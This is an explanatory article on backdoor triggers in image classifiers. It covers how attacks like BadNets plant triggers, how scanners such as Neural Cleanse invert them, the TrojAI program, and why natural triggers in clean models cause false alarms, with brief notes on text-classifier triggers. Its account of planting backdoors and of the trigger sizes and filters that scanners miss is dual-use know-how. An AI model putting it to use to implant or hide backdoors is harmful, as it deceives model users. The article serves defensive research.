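# Natural triggers in clean image classifiers and the false alarms they cause in backdoor scanning

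## How scanners search a classifier for a hidden trigger

A backdoor scanner is a program that checks whether someone has tampered with a trained image classifier. Many scanners look for a trigger, a small pattern, such as a colored square, that makes the classifier assign almost any image containing it to one particular class. An attacker can train a classifier to respond this way, but classifiers that nobody has tampered with often respond to small patterns too. A scanner that finds one of these natural triggers in a clean model raises a false alarm. How serious this problem is depends on how the scanner searches and on what its designers infer when it finds a trigger.

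### The classifier, the attack and the buyer

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and outputs a probability for each class on a fixed list. The class with the highest probability is the label. The model computes these probabilities using its weights, often millions of numbers. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the model's outputs are from the right answers on a large collection of labelled images. The developer then checks the model's accuracy on labelled images not used in training.

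Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) showed in *BadNets* that this last check proves little. They copied a share of the training images, added a small pattern to the copies, gave them the label they wanted the pattern to produce, and trained a network on the originals and copies together. The network learned the ordinary task and also learned to give that label to images with the pattern. With handwritten digits, a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner was enough. The attack failed on at most 0.09% of the digits with the added pattern, and the error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points.

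They then attacked a detector of U.S. traffic signs, using a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. The network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. This percentage is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of images carrying the trigger that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen class. On clean signs, the network averaged 89.3% accuracy, against 90.0% for one trained without the backdoor. The researchers also stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. A buyer who tests such a network on ordinary pictures won't notice the backdoor, because those pictures don't contain the trigger.

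In this example, the yellow square is an injected trigger, "stop" is the source class and "speed limit" is the target class. A backdoored model is a classifier that someone has deliberately trained or altered to predict a target class when a trigger is present. A clean model is one whose training data and training procedure were not tampered with.

Training a network is expensive and can take weeks on many processors, so people send the job to a cloud service or download a finished network and adapt it to their own task. Either way, they end up with a model whose history they don't know. Adapting a network does not reliably remove a backdoor. When Gu and colleagues retrained a backdoored U.S. sign network on clean Swedish signs, the new network was 74.9% accurate on clean images and 61.6% accurate on images stamped with the trigger.

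Xiang, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Revealing Perceptible Backdoors in DNNs, Without the Training Set*, also describe the operator of an old system whose training data no longer exists and the owner of a phone app who never had the data. Such users have the trained model and a small set of clean labelled images, enough to measure accuracy but too few to train a replacement. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *ABS*, point to published models that come with only one test image per class.

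### The search for a single class

With no training data and no stamped image to look at, a scanner has to reconstruct a trigger from the behavior of the model alone. Researchers call this trigger inversion. The standard version comes from Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, the 2019 paper behind the scanner of the same name. It begins with a formula for stamping a pattern onto an image:

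x' = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ δ

Here x is the clean image and δ is the pattern, which has a color for every pixel in the image. The mask m holds one number between 0 and 1 for each pixel position, and ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. Where m is 1, the pattern replaces the image; where m is 0, the image is unchanged; and where m is 0.3, the result is 30% pattern and 70% image. An attacker can paste a white 4 × 4 square into the corner of a 32 × 32 photograph by setting δ to white and m to 1 at the square's 16 pixels and 0 elsewhere. The mask then sums to 16, and the square covers 1.6% of the picture. An attacker's mask normally contains only zeros and ones, but scanners allow fractions so that an optimizer can change the mask gradually.

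The search looks for the m and δ that make the following sum, taken over the available clean images, as small as possible:

Σ ℓ(f(x'), t) + λ · ‖m‖₁

Here f is the classifier and t is the class being examined. The loss ℓ is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that f assigns to t. It is about 4.6 when that probability is 1% and about 0.01 when it is 99%. The term ‖m‖₁ is the sum of the mask's values, the usual measure of trigger size, and λ sets how heavily the search penalizes size. If λ were zero, the search could cover the whole image with a picture of class t, while if λ were very large, the mask would shrink to nothing and the classifier's labels would not change.

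For one class, the procedure runs as follows.

1. The scanner picks a class t, treats it as a possible target, and collects clean images from the other classes.
2. It gives m and δ random starting values, stamps the result onto the images and runs them through the classifier.
3. It computes the objective and its gradient, that is, the direction in which each entry of m and δ should move to bring the objective down. The classifier's own weights stay fixed throughout.
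4. It shifts m and δ a little in that direction, stamps the images again, and repeats. Along the way it adjusts λ, so that the pattern shrinks without losing its effect. Wang and colleagues require more than 99% of the clean images to end up in class t.
5. When the objective stops improving, the scanner records the pattern and its size.

A mask can have a small sum and still change most of the image faintly, so some researchers measure a trigger's size by counting changed pixels instead. In *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning*, Tao, Shen and colleagues ran the Neural Cleanse search on an ordinary classifier of small photographs, looking for a pattern that makes it label airplanes as dogs. The search found one that changed 725 pixels, many of them by less than a tenth, and worked on 66% of the test airplanes. Their own search, which drops the mask and penalizes pixel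 changes directly, found a pattern of 39 pixels that worked on 83%.

Both results concern the same pair of classes, and the gap between them comes from the optimization. Because the mask and the pattern are multiplied together, the Neural Cleanse search can settle in a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves even though a better one exists. An inversion therefore gives only an upper bound on the size of the smallest trigger, since it shows that a pattern of a certain size and strength exists but can't rule out a smaller one.

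### From one class to a verdict

Neural Cleanse repeats the search for every class and compares the sizes of the patterns it finds. Let s(c) be the size of the smallest pattern that sends all images to class c, and let T be an attacker's trigger for the target class t. Then s(t) can be no larger than the size of T, because T is itself such a pattern. This is nearly true by definition, as long as the trigger works on almost every image. Detection also requires s(t) to be far smaller than s(c) for every other class c. Wang and colleagues offer this second inequality as an intuition. They reason that a pattern for an untouched class has to move images all the way across the ordinary boundaries between classes, while a backdoor creates a shortcut, and that an attacker who wants to avoid notice will keep the trigger small.

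Their experiments fit the intuition. The scanner flags a class when its trigger is much smaller than the median over all classes, as measured by a score called the anomaly index, and by this rule it caught all six backdoored models in the main test and passed their clean counterparts. It also recovered triggers no larger than those the attackers had used:

| Classifier | Size of injected trigger | Size of recovered trigger |
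|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 16 | 12.00 |
| German traffic signs | 16 | 14.71 |
| Faces from YouTube videos | 25 | 22.79 |
| Faces of public figures | 576 | 171.11 |
| Faces, square trigger tied to chosen neurons | 3,481 | 311.24 |
| Faces, watermark trigger tied to chosen neurons | 3,598 | 574.24 |

In the first four models, the recovered pattern was in the same place as the original and looked roughly like it. In the last two, whose attackers had chosen particular inner neurons and retrained the network around them, the recovered pattern was elsewhere in the image and looked different. Inversion finds a pattern that works as a trigger, but not necessarily one that anyone planted.

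ABS, the other foundational scanner, starts by testing individual neurons. It raises and lowers one neuron's output while holding the rest of that layer fixed, and checks whether one class's score rises above all the others on every available image. For each neuron that has this effect, it inverts a trigger, and it reports a backdoor if the trigger moves the images to that class. Liu and colleagues tested ABS on 177 backdoored and 144 clean models and, with one image per class, detected over 90% of the backdoors in most settings. Later inversion methods mostly kept the Neural Cleanse objective, and Tao and colleagues count ABS among the methods that build on it.

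So far the trigger has been universal: it moves images of every class to the target. An attacker can also train a class-pair trigger, which moves images of one source class and is meant to leave the others alone. Its ASR counts only images of that source class. A search across all classes at once may miss such a trigger, so the scanner has to try every ordered pair of classes, using images of one source class at a time. For a model with 25 classes this means 600 searches instead of 25. Wang and colleagues needed 14.6 seconds per class, or 5.2 hours in all, for a face classifier with 1,283 classes. At the same speed, its pairs would take about nine months. (They also describe a shortcut for universal triggers, which stops most searches early and cuts the 5.2 hours to 1.3.)

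The two kinds of trigger overlap in practice. Xiang and colleagues note that a trigger trained on a single source class may also make the classifier mislabel images from other classes.

### The TrojAI program

Six backdoored models provide little evidence of how well a scanner works. The largest test bed comes from TrojAI, a program of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the U.S. intelligence agencies. According to the program's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), IARPA announced TrojAI in 2019, started it in 2020 and extended it in 2022. The program addressed the problem of an organization that receives a finished model from a vendor or a public repository and must decide whether to trust it. The test team trained 19,264 models for tasks ranging from image recognition to language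 and malware detection, and put triggers into roughly half of them.

In each round of the work, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a training set of models, each labeled to show whether it contained a trigger. Research teams built detectors and submitted them as sealed software packages. NIST ran the packages on a hidden test set, on machines cut off from the network, so that no team could inspect the test models by hand.

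Four image-classification rounds between June 2020 and February 2021 account for 5,759 of the models. Their images are synthetic, with invented traffic signs placed on photographs of streets and roads. The first round, NIST's *image-classification-jun2020*, was fairly uniform. Its 1,000 training models used three network designs, and each model distinguished five signs. Every trigger was a single-color polygon with three to twelve sides, placed on the sign.

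The second round, NIST's *image-classification-aug2020*, was much harder. It had 1,104 training models and 144 hidden test models, in 22 network designs, with 5 to 25 classes each. The attack could cover one source class, two, or all of them, and triggers took up between 2% and 25% of the image area. A detector got only 10 or 20 clean example images per class. Some triggers were still polygons, but others were Instagram filters, which recolor the whole picture. The stamping formula can't describe a filter, because m and δ are fixed and a filter's change to each pixel depends on the image.

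To make class-pair triggers behave as intended, the builders also stamped the polygon on some training images from other classes and left their labels correct, so the model learned to respond to the polygon only on the source class. Reese and colleagues say the builders also tried to make the models accurate and resistant to adversarial examples (inputs optimized to fool a finished model), so that detectors would not mistake ordinary weaknesses for triggers. False positives remained "a major issue". Reese and colleagues rate trigger inversion as arguably the more successful of the teams' two main detection approaches, especially as models grew. The other approach looks for statistical oddities in the weights.

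These rounds are useful for studying false alarms because the models' labels are known, but the labels record only what the builders did to each model. A software bug left four of the first round's training models labeled as poisoned even though they contained no trigger. The label "clean" guarantees that nobody inserted a trigger, but some small pattern may still work like one.

### The inference behind a verdict

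A scanner of the Neural Cleanse type never observes tampering. It observes a pattern and its size, and reaches the rest by argument:

1. An injected trigger leaves a small pattern that inversion can find.
2. Clean classes need much larger patterns.
3. A threshold separates the two.
4. So a small pattern indicates tampering.

Premise 1 has well-documented exceptions. Liu and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse on one network design trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. It detected every trigger covering up to 4% of the image, 40% of those covering 6%, and none that were larger. It also does poorly when the trigger is an image filter. In these cases the scanner misses backdoored models but doesn't flag clean ones, so premises 2 and 3 are the ones that matter for false alarms.

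Doubts about premise 2 arose soon after the method appeared. In another experiment on CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues planted a yellow rectangle as the trigger for "airplane" and ran the Neural Cleanse search on the resulting classifier. In 60% of runs, the search recovered something close to the rectangle. In the other 40%, it returned a shape that looked like a wing, and for "deer", a class that nobody had attacked, it produced what was probably an antler. A wing or an antler is real evidence for its class, and nothing in an objective that favors small, effective patterns rules it out. Whether clean classes need large patterns therefore depends on how much of a feature like an antler is enough to make the classifier predict the class, and the intuition about shortcuts does not settle that.

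Premise 3 could fail even if injected triggers were smaller on average. In *EX-RAY*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) found that polygon triggers in the 276 second-round TrojAI models that had them ranged from 85 to 3,200 pixels. A scanner meant to catch the largest has to treat patterns of up to 3,200 pixels as suspicious, but with that limit it also finds such patterns in many of the clean models. A lower limit avoids some of these false alarms but misses the larger injected triggers.

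## What counts as a natural trigger

The wing and the antler in the CIFAR-10 experiment look like natural triggers, but counting such patterns requires a rule for what to include. A photograph of a deer pasted over an entire picture also makes a classifier predict "deer", and that is not a fault in the classifier. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives an explicit rule, and a revised version appeared in *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Cheng and colleagues, 2024). Roughly, a clean model has a natural backdoor if one fixed transformation of the input changes the model's label while people still see the original class.

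### Four properties

As before, f is the classifier and t the target class. Let g be the transformation, v the source class and L a loss such as cross-entropy. Tao and colleagues require four things:

- Functionality: the average of L(f(x), y) over ordinary images x with correct labels y is at most a small number η, so the model is accurate.
- Exploitability: the average of L(f(g(x)), t) over images of class v is at most a small number τ, so the transformed images end up in class t.
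- Uniformity: the same g does this for most images of class v.
- Human perception stability: the average of L(fʰ(g(x)), fʰ(x)) is at most a small number γ, where fʰ is an imagined function that labels images as a person would.

For a universal trigger, the average in the exploitability condition runs over images of every class.

The accuracy requirement excludes inaccurate models. If a classifier labels every picture "dog", any pattern will seem to work as a trigger for "dog". The TrojAI test team encountered a milder form of this problem. Reese and colleagues point out that a network that consistently mislabels one category may contain a trigger or may just be badly trained.

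The threshold τ implies a minimum ASR. When the model assigns an image to a class other than t, the probability of t is at most one half, so the cross-entropy is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. If the average loss is τ, the share of images assigned to other classes is at most τ/0.69. A τ of 0.069 guarantees an ASR of at least 90%. Tao and colleagues do not give a value for τ, and they report the ASR itself in their experiments.

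Because g is a function, it can meet the uniformity requirement while putting a different pattern in a different place on each image, as long as a fixed rule determines both. Read literally, this would also allow a program that computes a new attack for every image, since such a program is a fixed rule too. In practice, the limited form of g excludes such programs. Tao and colleagues search either over masks and patterns, which may depend on the image, or over one adjustable layer between a network that turns images into features and another that turns features back into images. The Neural Cleanse search is stricter, with one mask and one pattern for all images.

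Human perception stability allows visible changes. A yellow square on a stop sign is easy to see, but drivers still recognize the sign as a stop sign.

### A distance instead of a person

Nobody has the function fʰ, so the working version of the definition replaces it with a measurement. A function h maps the image into some chosen space before and after the transformation, and the requirement becomes

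φ(h(g(x)), h(x)) ≤ β,

where φ is a distance and β a small bound. For a pasted patch, h leaves the image as it is and φ counts the changed pixels (the L0 norm). For a change spread thinly over the picture, φ may be the largest change to any pixel (L∞) or the square root of the summed squared changes (L2). For an Instagram filter, h instead extracts the picture's style, for instance the mean and standard deviation of its pixel values, and φ measures how far the style has moved.

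The value of β comes from existing attacks. Tao and colleagues accept a natural trigger if it is no larger than the injected trigger of the same kind. The limit is 6% of the image for a patch whose position varies and 50% for an attack that joins two half-images, so a natural trigger is not always small.

The distance between the original and altered images is only a crude guide to whether a person would label them differently. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, give the example of a handwritten 1 with a horizontal line added at the top. The line covers few pixels, yet it should change the label. A tight limit on changed pixels would also wrongly exclude a color filter that confuses no viewer.

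### Why origin is not part of the definition

None of these conditions depends on how the model came to respond to g. Tao and colleagues left origin out deliberately, by analogy with software, where an attacker can exploit a security hole whether an intruder planted it or a programmer created it by mistake. Origin determines only whether the trigger counts as injected or natural. Whether an inspector can identify that origin from the finished model is a separate question.

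*Training with More Confidence* (Wang, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) describes triggers geometrically, which shows why the same definition can cover both natural and injected ones. If images had only three pixel values, (a, b, c), a trigger that set c to 0.9 would move every stamped image onto the plane c = 0.9. If the classifier assigns that whole plane to class t, the pattern is a universal trigger, whether the assignment came from an attacker or from ordinary training. With thousands of pixels, the trigger fixes the values under the mask and leaves the rest free, so the stamped images still lie on a flat slice of the space of possible images.

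Wang and colleagues nevertheless define a natural trojan more narrowly, by its cause. In their account, a model learns one from clean data when a strong pattern in that data corresponds to one label. A patch that worked for another reason, such as how the network happens to divide up the space between classes, would meet the four conditions above but not their definition.

### Adversarial examples, perturbations and patches

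Researchers had found several ways to fool clean models before anyone wrote about natural triggers. These methods differ from one another, and from injected triggers, mainly in how many images one pattern must work on and whether the attacker chooses the resulting label.

| | One pattern for many images | Chosen target class | Usual form of the change | Attacker alters the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
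| Adversarial example | No | Sometimes | Slight, over the whole image | No |
| Universal adversarial perturbation | Yes | No | Slight, over the whole image | No |
| Adversarial patch | Yes | Yes | Replaces part of the image | No |
| Injected trigger | Yes | Usually | Up to the attacker | Yes |

An adversarial example fails uniformity because the attacker computes the change for a single image, which makes the attack much easier. *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) cites an attack that fooled a network on most 32 × 32 photographs by changing one pixel in each. The attack could change a different pixel in each photograph, and any wrong label counted as a success. A patch has to be far larger if it must make the network predict a chosen class on all images, in any position.

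Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, showed that one slight change can fool a network on most images. They looked for a vector v to add to every image such that

‖v‖ₚ ≤ ξ and P(k(x + v) ≠ k(x)) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here k(x) is the predicted label, ξ limits the size of v under the chosen norm p, and 1 − δ is the share of images whose label must change. The algorithm goes through a set of images one at a time. If the current v leaves an image's label unchanged, it computes the smallest extra change that moves the image to a class boundary, adds it to v, and brings the result back within the size limit. It repeats this until v changes the labels of enough of the images.

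"Universal adversarial perturbations" reports tests on six networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Perturbations that altered each pixel value by at most 10, on a scale that runs to 255, changed the labels of 77.8% to 93.7% of images that weren't used to find them. A universal perturbation has no target class, since any change of label counts. Even so, in the network the paper examined most closely, most images ended up in one of a few dominant classes.

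Brown and colleagues made the target class part of the search. Their patch p maximizes

E[log Pr(t | A(p, x, l, r))],

where A pastes p onto image x at a random location l, after a random rotation and rescaling r. This is close to the Neural Cleanse objective, but without the penalty on size and with a pattern that has to work in any position. When the researchers put a printed patch on a table beside a banana, an ordinary network changed its label from "banana", with 97% confidence, to "toaster", with 99%.

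Such a patch can meet all four conditions. The model is accurate, one pattern sends most images to a chosen class, and a person looking at the table still sees a banana next to a sticker. An adversarial patch that stays within the size bound is therefore a natural trigger found by deliberate search. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov likewise call backdoors "closely related" to universal perturbations and adversarial patches. They argue that Neural Cleanse in effect searches for the smallest adversarial patch, so premise 2 of the scanner's argument is an assumption about how big such patches are in clean models.

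*Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan et al., 2020) describes a universal patch as a "ghost" backdoor, an intrinsic property of a clean model that has the effect of a backdoor. It proposes two ways in which injected triggers differ. An attacker can choose any trigger to inject, whereas a universal patch depends on the model. Injected triggers also usually succeed more often, especially when the attacker wants a particular target class.

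Both differences are matters of degree. Brown and colleagues disguised their patch as a tie-dye peace sign and it kept much of its effect, so the attacker has some choice over its appearance. A universal perturbation also isn't tied to a single model. One that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed for the VGG-19 network changed the labels of more than half the images in each of the other five networks. The attacker's freedom is also of limited use to a scanner, which has only the finished model.

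The evidence is mixed on whether success rates separate natural triggers from injected ones. In one TrojAI round, Reese and colleagues optimized patches of the same form as the injected triggers. Apart from patches that had recovered a real trigger, none exceeded an attack success rate of 80%, while the injected triggers were designed to work almost every time. But Tao and colleagues report a patch that covers 0.9% of the image and reaches 93.82% on a clean ImageNet network. Size doesn't cleanly separate natural from injected triggers either. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov injected a single-pixel trigger into an ImageNet model, which is far smaller than Tao's patch, but many attacks use triggers that are far larger.

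### Borderline cases

In *EX-RAY*, Liu and colleagues use "natural trigger" more broadly than the four conditions allow. They note that a model will very likely predict class t if a picture of that class replaces 80% of an image, and they count the replaced area as a natural trigger. The pasted picture is exploitable and uniform, but it fails human perception stability because a person would also label the image t. Still, as the picture shrinks from 80% of the image to 1%, there is no obvious size at which it stops being the main object and becomes a trigger. The bound β sets a cutoff, but it is based only on what attackers have done.

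The 50% cutoff is generous enough to allow an attack that joins half of one image to half of another. In the injected version, an airplane in a picture of a car might make the model predict "cat", which is wrong whether the picture is labeled a car or an airplane. For the natural version, Tao and colleagues use a mask with zeros over one half of the image and ones over the other, and optimize the pattern in the second half. This almost always succeeds on clean CIFAR-10 models, which they call "not surprising", because half an image of another class very likely changes the prediction. But it fits poorly with human perception stability, because a person might well give the same label as the model if the new half shows the target class.

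A patch that looks like a bird's beak is harder to classify. Liu and colleagues took a clean ImageNet model and found a 25 × 25 pixel patch that resembles the eye and beak of a junco, a small songbird. When the patch was stamped in the top left corner of hummingbird photographs, the model predicted "junco" for 78% of them. People would still see a hummingbird, so perception stability holds, though less securely if the patch were on the hummingbird's own head. Exploitability is less clear. The patch fails on 22% of the images, so the average loss is at least 0.15, and nobody has fixed a threshold for how small the loss must be.

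Liu and colleagues regard such patches as the inevitable result of natural differences between classes, not a fault in the model or an error by its maker. But the model may be partly at fault. When Brown and colleagues pasted a picture of a real toaster into their test images, it worked much less well than their optimized patch. A pattern that looks like a beak may likewise owe part of its effect to details that no real beak has.

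As reported, the hummingbird patch is also a class-pair trigger, so it meets the uniformity condition only if "most inputs" means most inputs of one class. The exploitability condition explicitly allows this, but counting class-pair triggers gives a clean model many more ways to qualify. With 1,000 classes there are 999,000 ordered pairs, some of them as similar as two small birds, and a trigger for any one pair is enough. Saying that a clean model has a natural trigger is therefore a much weaker claim when class-pair triggers count.

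### Names for the same thing, and one name for different things

Tao and colleagues wrote of "natural backdoors" in 2022 and changed the term to "inherent backdoors" in the later version. Reese and colleagues object to "trojan" because, they argue, it implies that someone intended to manipulate the model, while brittleness or a misleading feature does not. They prefer "natural vulnerability". Their objection applies equally to "backdoor" and is reasonable, since a false alarm is in effect an accusation. However, their report still uses "natural trojans" in its executive summary and its section on language models.

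Reese and colleagues define a natural vulnerability that arises in training as one or more features of the input that, when altered in a specific way, change the model's label without changing the true class. This definition requires no target class and sets no limit on size, so it covers more than small patches. Their example is a classifier of aerial photographs that has learned to associate soccer fields with schools. Someone could hide a military base from it by building a soccer field there.

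Elsewhere, "natural" describes the trigger's appearance rather than its origin. In a 2022 paper, *Finding Naturally Occurring Physical Backdoors in Image Datasets*, Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues use "natural backdoor" for everyday objects that already appear in many training photographs. They count how often each pair of objects appears together in ImageNet and in Open Images, another large photograph collection, and use the counts to build a network of links between objects. A good candidate trigger has strong links to many other objects that rarely appear with one another. Jeans, for example, appear in photographs of skateboards, guitars, high heels and motorcycles.

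The photographs are unaltered at this stage. Jeans become a trigger only when an attacker changes the labels of the photographs that contain them to a target class and trains a model on the result. Because the attacker has tampered with the training data, the trigger is injected. Gao and colleagues use "natural trigger" in the same way for black-framed glasses that an attacker has trained a face recognition system to respond to. Reese and colleagues note that in work on text classifiers, the phrase can mean a deliberately inserted passage that fits the grammar and context of the surrounding sentences. A reader may not notice anything odd about the passage, but an attacker has trained the model to respond to it.

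## How common and how strong natural triggers are

Two teams have searched clean image classifiers systematically for natural triggers, and their results seem to conflict. Tao and colleagues, who proposed the four conditions above, found natural triggers in all 54 public models they examined, including small patches that worked on more than 90% of images. The TrojAI test team optimized patches against its own traffic-sign classifiers and found that, on clean models, no patch of the same form as an injected trigger had an ASR above 80%. The teams used different images, constrained the optimizer differently and measured success differently, which probably explains most of the difference in results.

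### A survey of public models

Tao and colleagues studied 54 widely downloaded models that are not suspected of having backdoors. They drew 20 at random from the 36 ordinary ImageNet classifiers on the website of PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, and another 20 from 32 CIFAR-10 classifiers in two popular code repositories. These 40 vision models cover 34 network designs. The other 14 models classify text, such as film reviews and news articles.

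For the vision models, they took 11 kinds of trigger that attackers have injected elsewhere and looked for a natural version of each. Their search minimizes the average over the available images of

L(f(g(x)), t) + λ · k · [φ(h(g(x)), h(x)) / β]ᵇ.

The first term is the loss from the exploitability condition, which falls as the model grows more confident that the altered images belong to the target class t. The fraction in brackets is the size of the change divided by the limit β. The constants λ and k set the weight of the penalty, and the power b is greater than 1. If b were 4, a trigger at half the limit would get one-sixteenth of the penalty of one at the limit. The Neural Cleanse penalty rises linearly with the size of the mask, so its search favors the smaller of two triggers that both reach the required strength. In the search used by Tao and colleagues, shrinking a trigger that is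 already well within the limit lowers the penalty very little, so the search favors a strong trigger of acceptable size.

For each model, they tested only five or six random target classes for universal triggers and three to five random class pairs for class-pair triggers. They built most kinds of trigger from 100 images for a CIFAR-10 model and 300 for an ImageNet model, but triggers that change from image to image needed a few thousand. They then measured the ASR on the whole test set, or on all test images of the source class for a class-pair trigger.

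They found 315 natural triggers, about six per model, within the size limits described earlier, which come from injected triggers. They don't say what ASR a pattern needed to be counted, and the total can't include every pattern that worked. On the CIFAR-10 models alone, fixed patches and half-image replacements succeeded for most of the eight or more targets and pairs tried on each model, and those successes would already add up to about 300. The total of 315 is more likely a count of combinations of a model and a kind of trigger. The vision models alone have 440 such combinations.

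Tao and colleagues counted 56 models in the 2022 preprint because they included two that analyze compiled computer programs. The published version has 54 models but still reports 315 triggers.

Replacing half the picture worked on virtually all the models, so it is not very surprising that every model had at least one natural trigger. Small patches are better evidence, and the clearest example is the patch mentioned earlier, which covers 0.9% of the picture and has an ASR of 93.82%. Tao and colleagues found it in a VGG16 from the PyTorch site and tested it on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. For comparison, they show an injected trigger from an earlier backdoored ImageNet model. That trigger covers 4.6% of the picture, about five times the area.

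### Strength by kind of trigger

On CIFAR-10, ASR depends heavily on the form of the trigger. For each of the 20 models, Tao and colleagues report the highest ASR among the targets they tried. The table gives the average of those 20 figures for universal and class-pair triggers, and the range for universal triggers.

| Kind of trigger | Universal, average ASR | Universal, range across models | Class pair, average ASR |
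|---|---|---|---|
| Patch in a fixed position | 88.31% | 75.89–95.54% | 94.52% |
| Patch whose position varies | 83.58% | 59.10–97.96% | 89.22% |
| A few pixels, with shape and position set for each image | 57.73% | 37.46–82.08% | 46.99% |
| Half of the image replaced | 99.95% | 99.86–100.00% | 99.96% |
| Slight warping of the image | 31.50% | 18.90–46.38% | 44.50% |
| Faint noise over the whole image | 95.53% | 73.45–99.60% | 91.22% |
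| Semi-transparent overlay | 86.39% | 61.34–99.91% | 94.67% |
| Imitation of a reflection in glass | 79.72% | 60.47–91.89% | 83.92% |
| Faint stripes | 68.65% | 39.32–86.31% | 73.45% |
| Color filter | 67.99% | 29.51–94.41% | 68.31% |
| Change of style, such as sunrise light | 89.78% | 74.12–98.08% | 96.64% |

Random guessing among ten classes would give 10%, so even the weakest kind does better than chance. Fixed patches, the kind that scanners are best at finding, exceed 80% on 17 of the 20 models. But only three models have a universal patch above 95%, and none reaches 96%, whereas attackers usually get close to 100% with a trigger they train into the model.

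These are the best results from several attempts, so they overstate how well triggers work on a typical target. For example, class-pair patches have a higher average in the table than universal patches, but Tao and colleagues note that class-pair patches generally did worse across all the attempts. A few class pairs are very easy to attack and others are hard, and the table records only the easiest pair tried on each model. Tao and colleagues suggest that a class-pair trigger has to exploit whatever distinguishes two particular classes, which some models learn more robustly than others.

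Image warping is the only trigger type for which the search for natural triggers clearly failed. Tao and colleagues conclude that natural warping triggers do not exist, because such small twists of lines don't occur in real photographs. The result may also reflect their search method. They represented warping with a single convolutional layer, which applies the same operation across the whole picture, while a warp shifts different parts by different amounts. A better-suited search might find more, although they report that the same method recovered injected triggers effectively.

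The list of 11 kinds is not exhaustive either, since it contains only tricks attackers had already published. To test this, Tao and colleagues invented another kind. They converted each image into its spatial frequencies, which describe how finely the brightness varies across the picture, and searched for a small fixed change there. In the ordinary image, the change looked like raindrops or ripples on water. With one class as the target, the change had an average ASR of 89.40% over the 20 CIFAR-10 models.

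The ImageNet models were about as vulnerable to patches. Almost all the universal patches had an ASR above 80%, even though each model has 1,000 classes. These networks were harder to fool with a patch that moved around the picture, but one such patch, at 6% of the image, made a DenseNet-161 classify every test picture of a cat as a bird. The tests covered only five or six target classes out of 1,000. If most randomly chosen targets have a strong patch, the class that is easiest to target may have a smaller or stronger one that nobody has looked for.

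All 14 language models also had triggers of at most ten words with an ASR above 80%. For one film-review classifier, adding the word "tomatoes" reversed the classification of about 90% of test reviews.

### What existing scanners found in the same models

Tao and colleagues also ran three scanners designed to find injected triggers on these models. Neural Cleanse found 24 natural triggers with a high ASR, ABS found 53, and a third scanner, called DualTanh in the preprint and Pixel in the published version, found 65. This third scanner searches without a mask and produced the 39-pixel airplane-to-dog pattern described earlier.

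They present these totals as poor coverage compared with their own 315. That is a fair criticism for someone looking for vulnerabilities, but the gap is weak evidence of how well each scanner searches for patches. All the triggers that the three scanners found were patches, which is what those scanners look for, while the 315 cover 11 kinds of trigger and include text.

None of these models contained an injected trigger, so a scanner could mistake any of the 65 patterns for an attacker's work. The scanner with the better optimizer found the most patterns, which suggests that improving the search without changing the verdict rule could produce more false alarms. However, these totals are not counts of false alarms. Neural Cleanse compares a model's classes with one another, so it can find a strong natural trigger and still pass the model.

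### Patches on synthetic traffic signs

The TrojAI test team had reason to look for natural triggers because the program scored detectors on how well they separated clean models from backdoored ones. If a clean model contained a patch as effective as an injected trigger, a detector that correctly found the patch would lose points, and the scores would depend partly on which clean models happened to be in the test set.

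The team examined this in the eleventh round. The round's test set had 216 models, half of them backdoored, according to NIST's *image-classification-sep2022* page. The models sorted synthetic traffic signs like those of the earlier rounds into as many as 130 classes. They were either convolutional networks (ResNet50 and MobileNetV2), which slide small filters across the picture, or vision transformers (ViT-B/32), which cut the picture into squares and learn how the squares relate to one another.

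The injected triggers were either Instagram filters or polygons placed on the sign. Some worked only in a certain part of the sign, or only with the right color or texture. As in the second round, the builders also stamped triggers where they were not meant to work and left the labels correct. They did the same to some of the clean models' training images, which trained those models to ignore polygons.

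Detectors in the program mostly used trigger inversion to find polygons, so the team concentrated on polygon patches. An attacker could stick a polygon on a real sign, whereas many digital patches would be hard to reproduce on a street. The original image generator puts the polygon on the sign, puts the sign in the street and then adds effects such as rain and fog. The weather effects and trial-and-error placement don't provide the gradient that an optimizer needs, so the team worked around these steps. The resulting images were essentially identical to the ones used in training, and the team could optimize the patch in them.

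It tested two positions and three sizes:

- In the background, the patch sat in the top right corner and measured 16, 32 or 48 pixels in an image 256 pixels wide.
- On the sign, it covered 5–15%, 35–50% or 50–75% of the sign's area. The smallest of these corresponds to the injected polygons.

For each model and each combination of position and size, the team ran five searches, each with a different random starting point and a randomly chosen source class. They searched for triggers that made the model misclassify the images and made the errors consistent across images, without specifying a particular target.

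Patch size had the largest effect on ASR. The largest background patch had a high ASR on nearly every model, apparently because the model treated it as the main sign in the picture. The medium patch had a slightly lower ASR and varied more. With the smallest patch, the median ASR of the five attempts was usually below 20%, although some attempts on some models still had a very high ASR. Patches on the sign followed the same pattern, but small ones worked better there than in the background, probably because they covered part of the sign the model was classifying.

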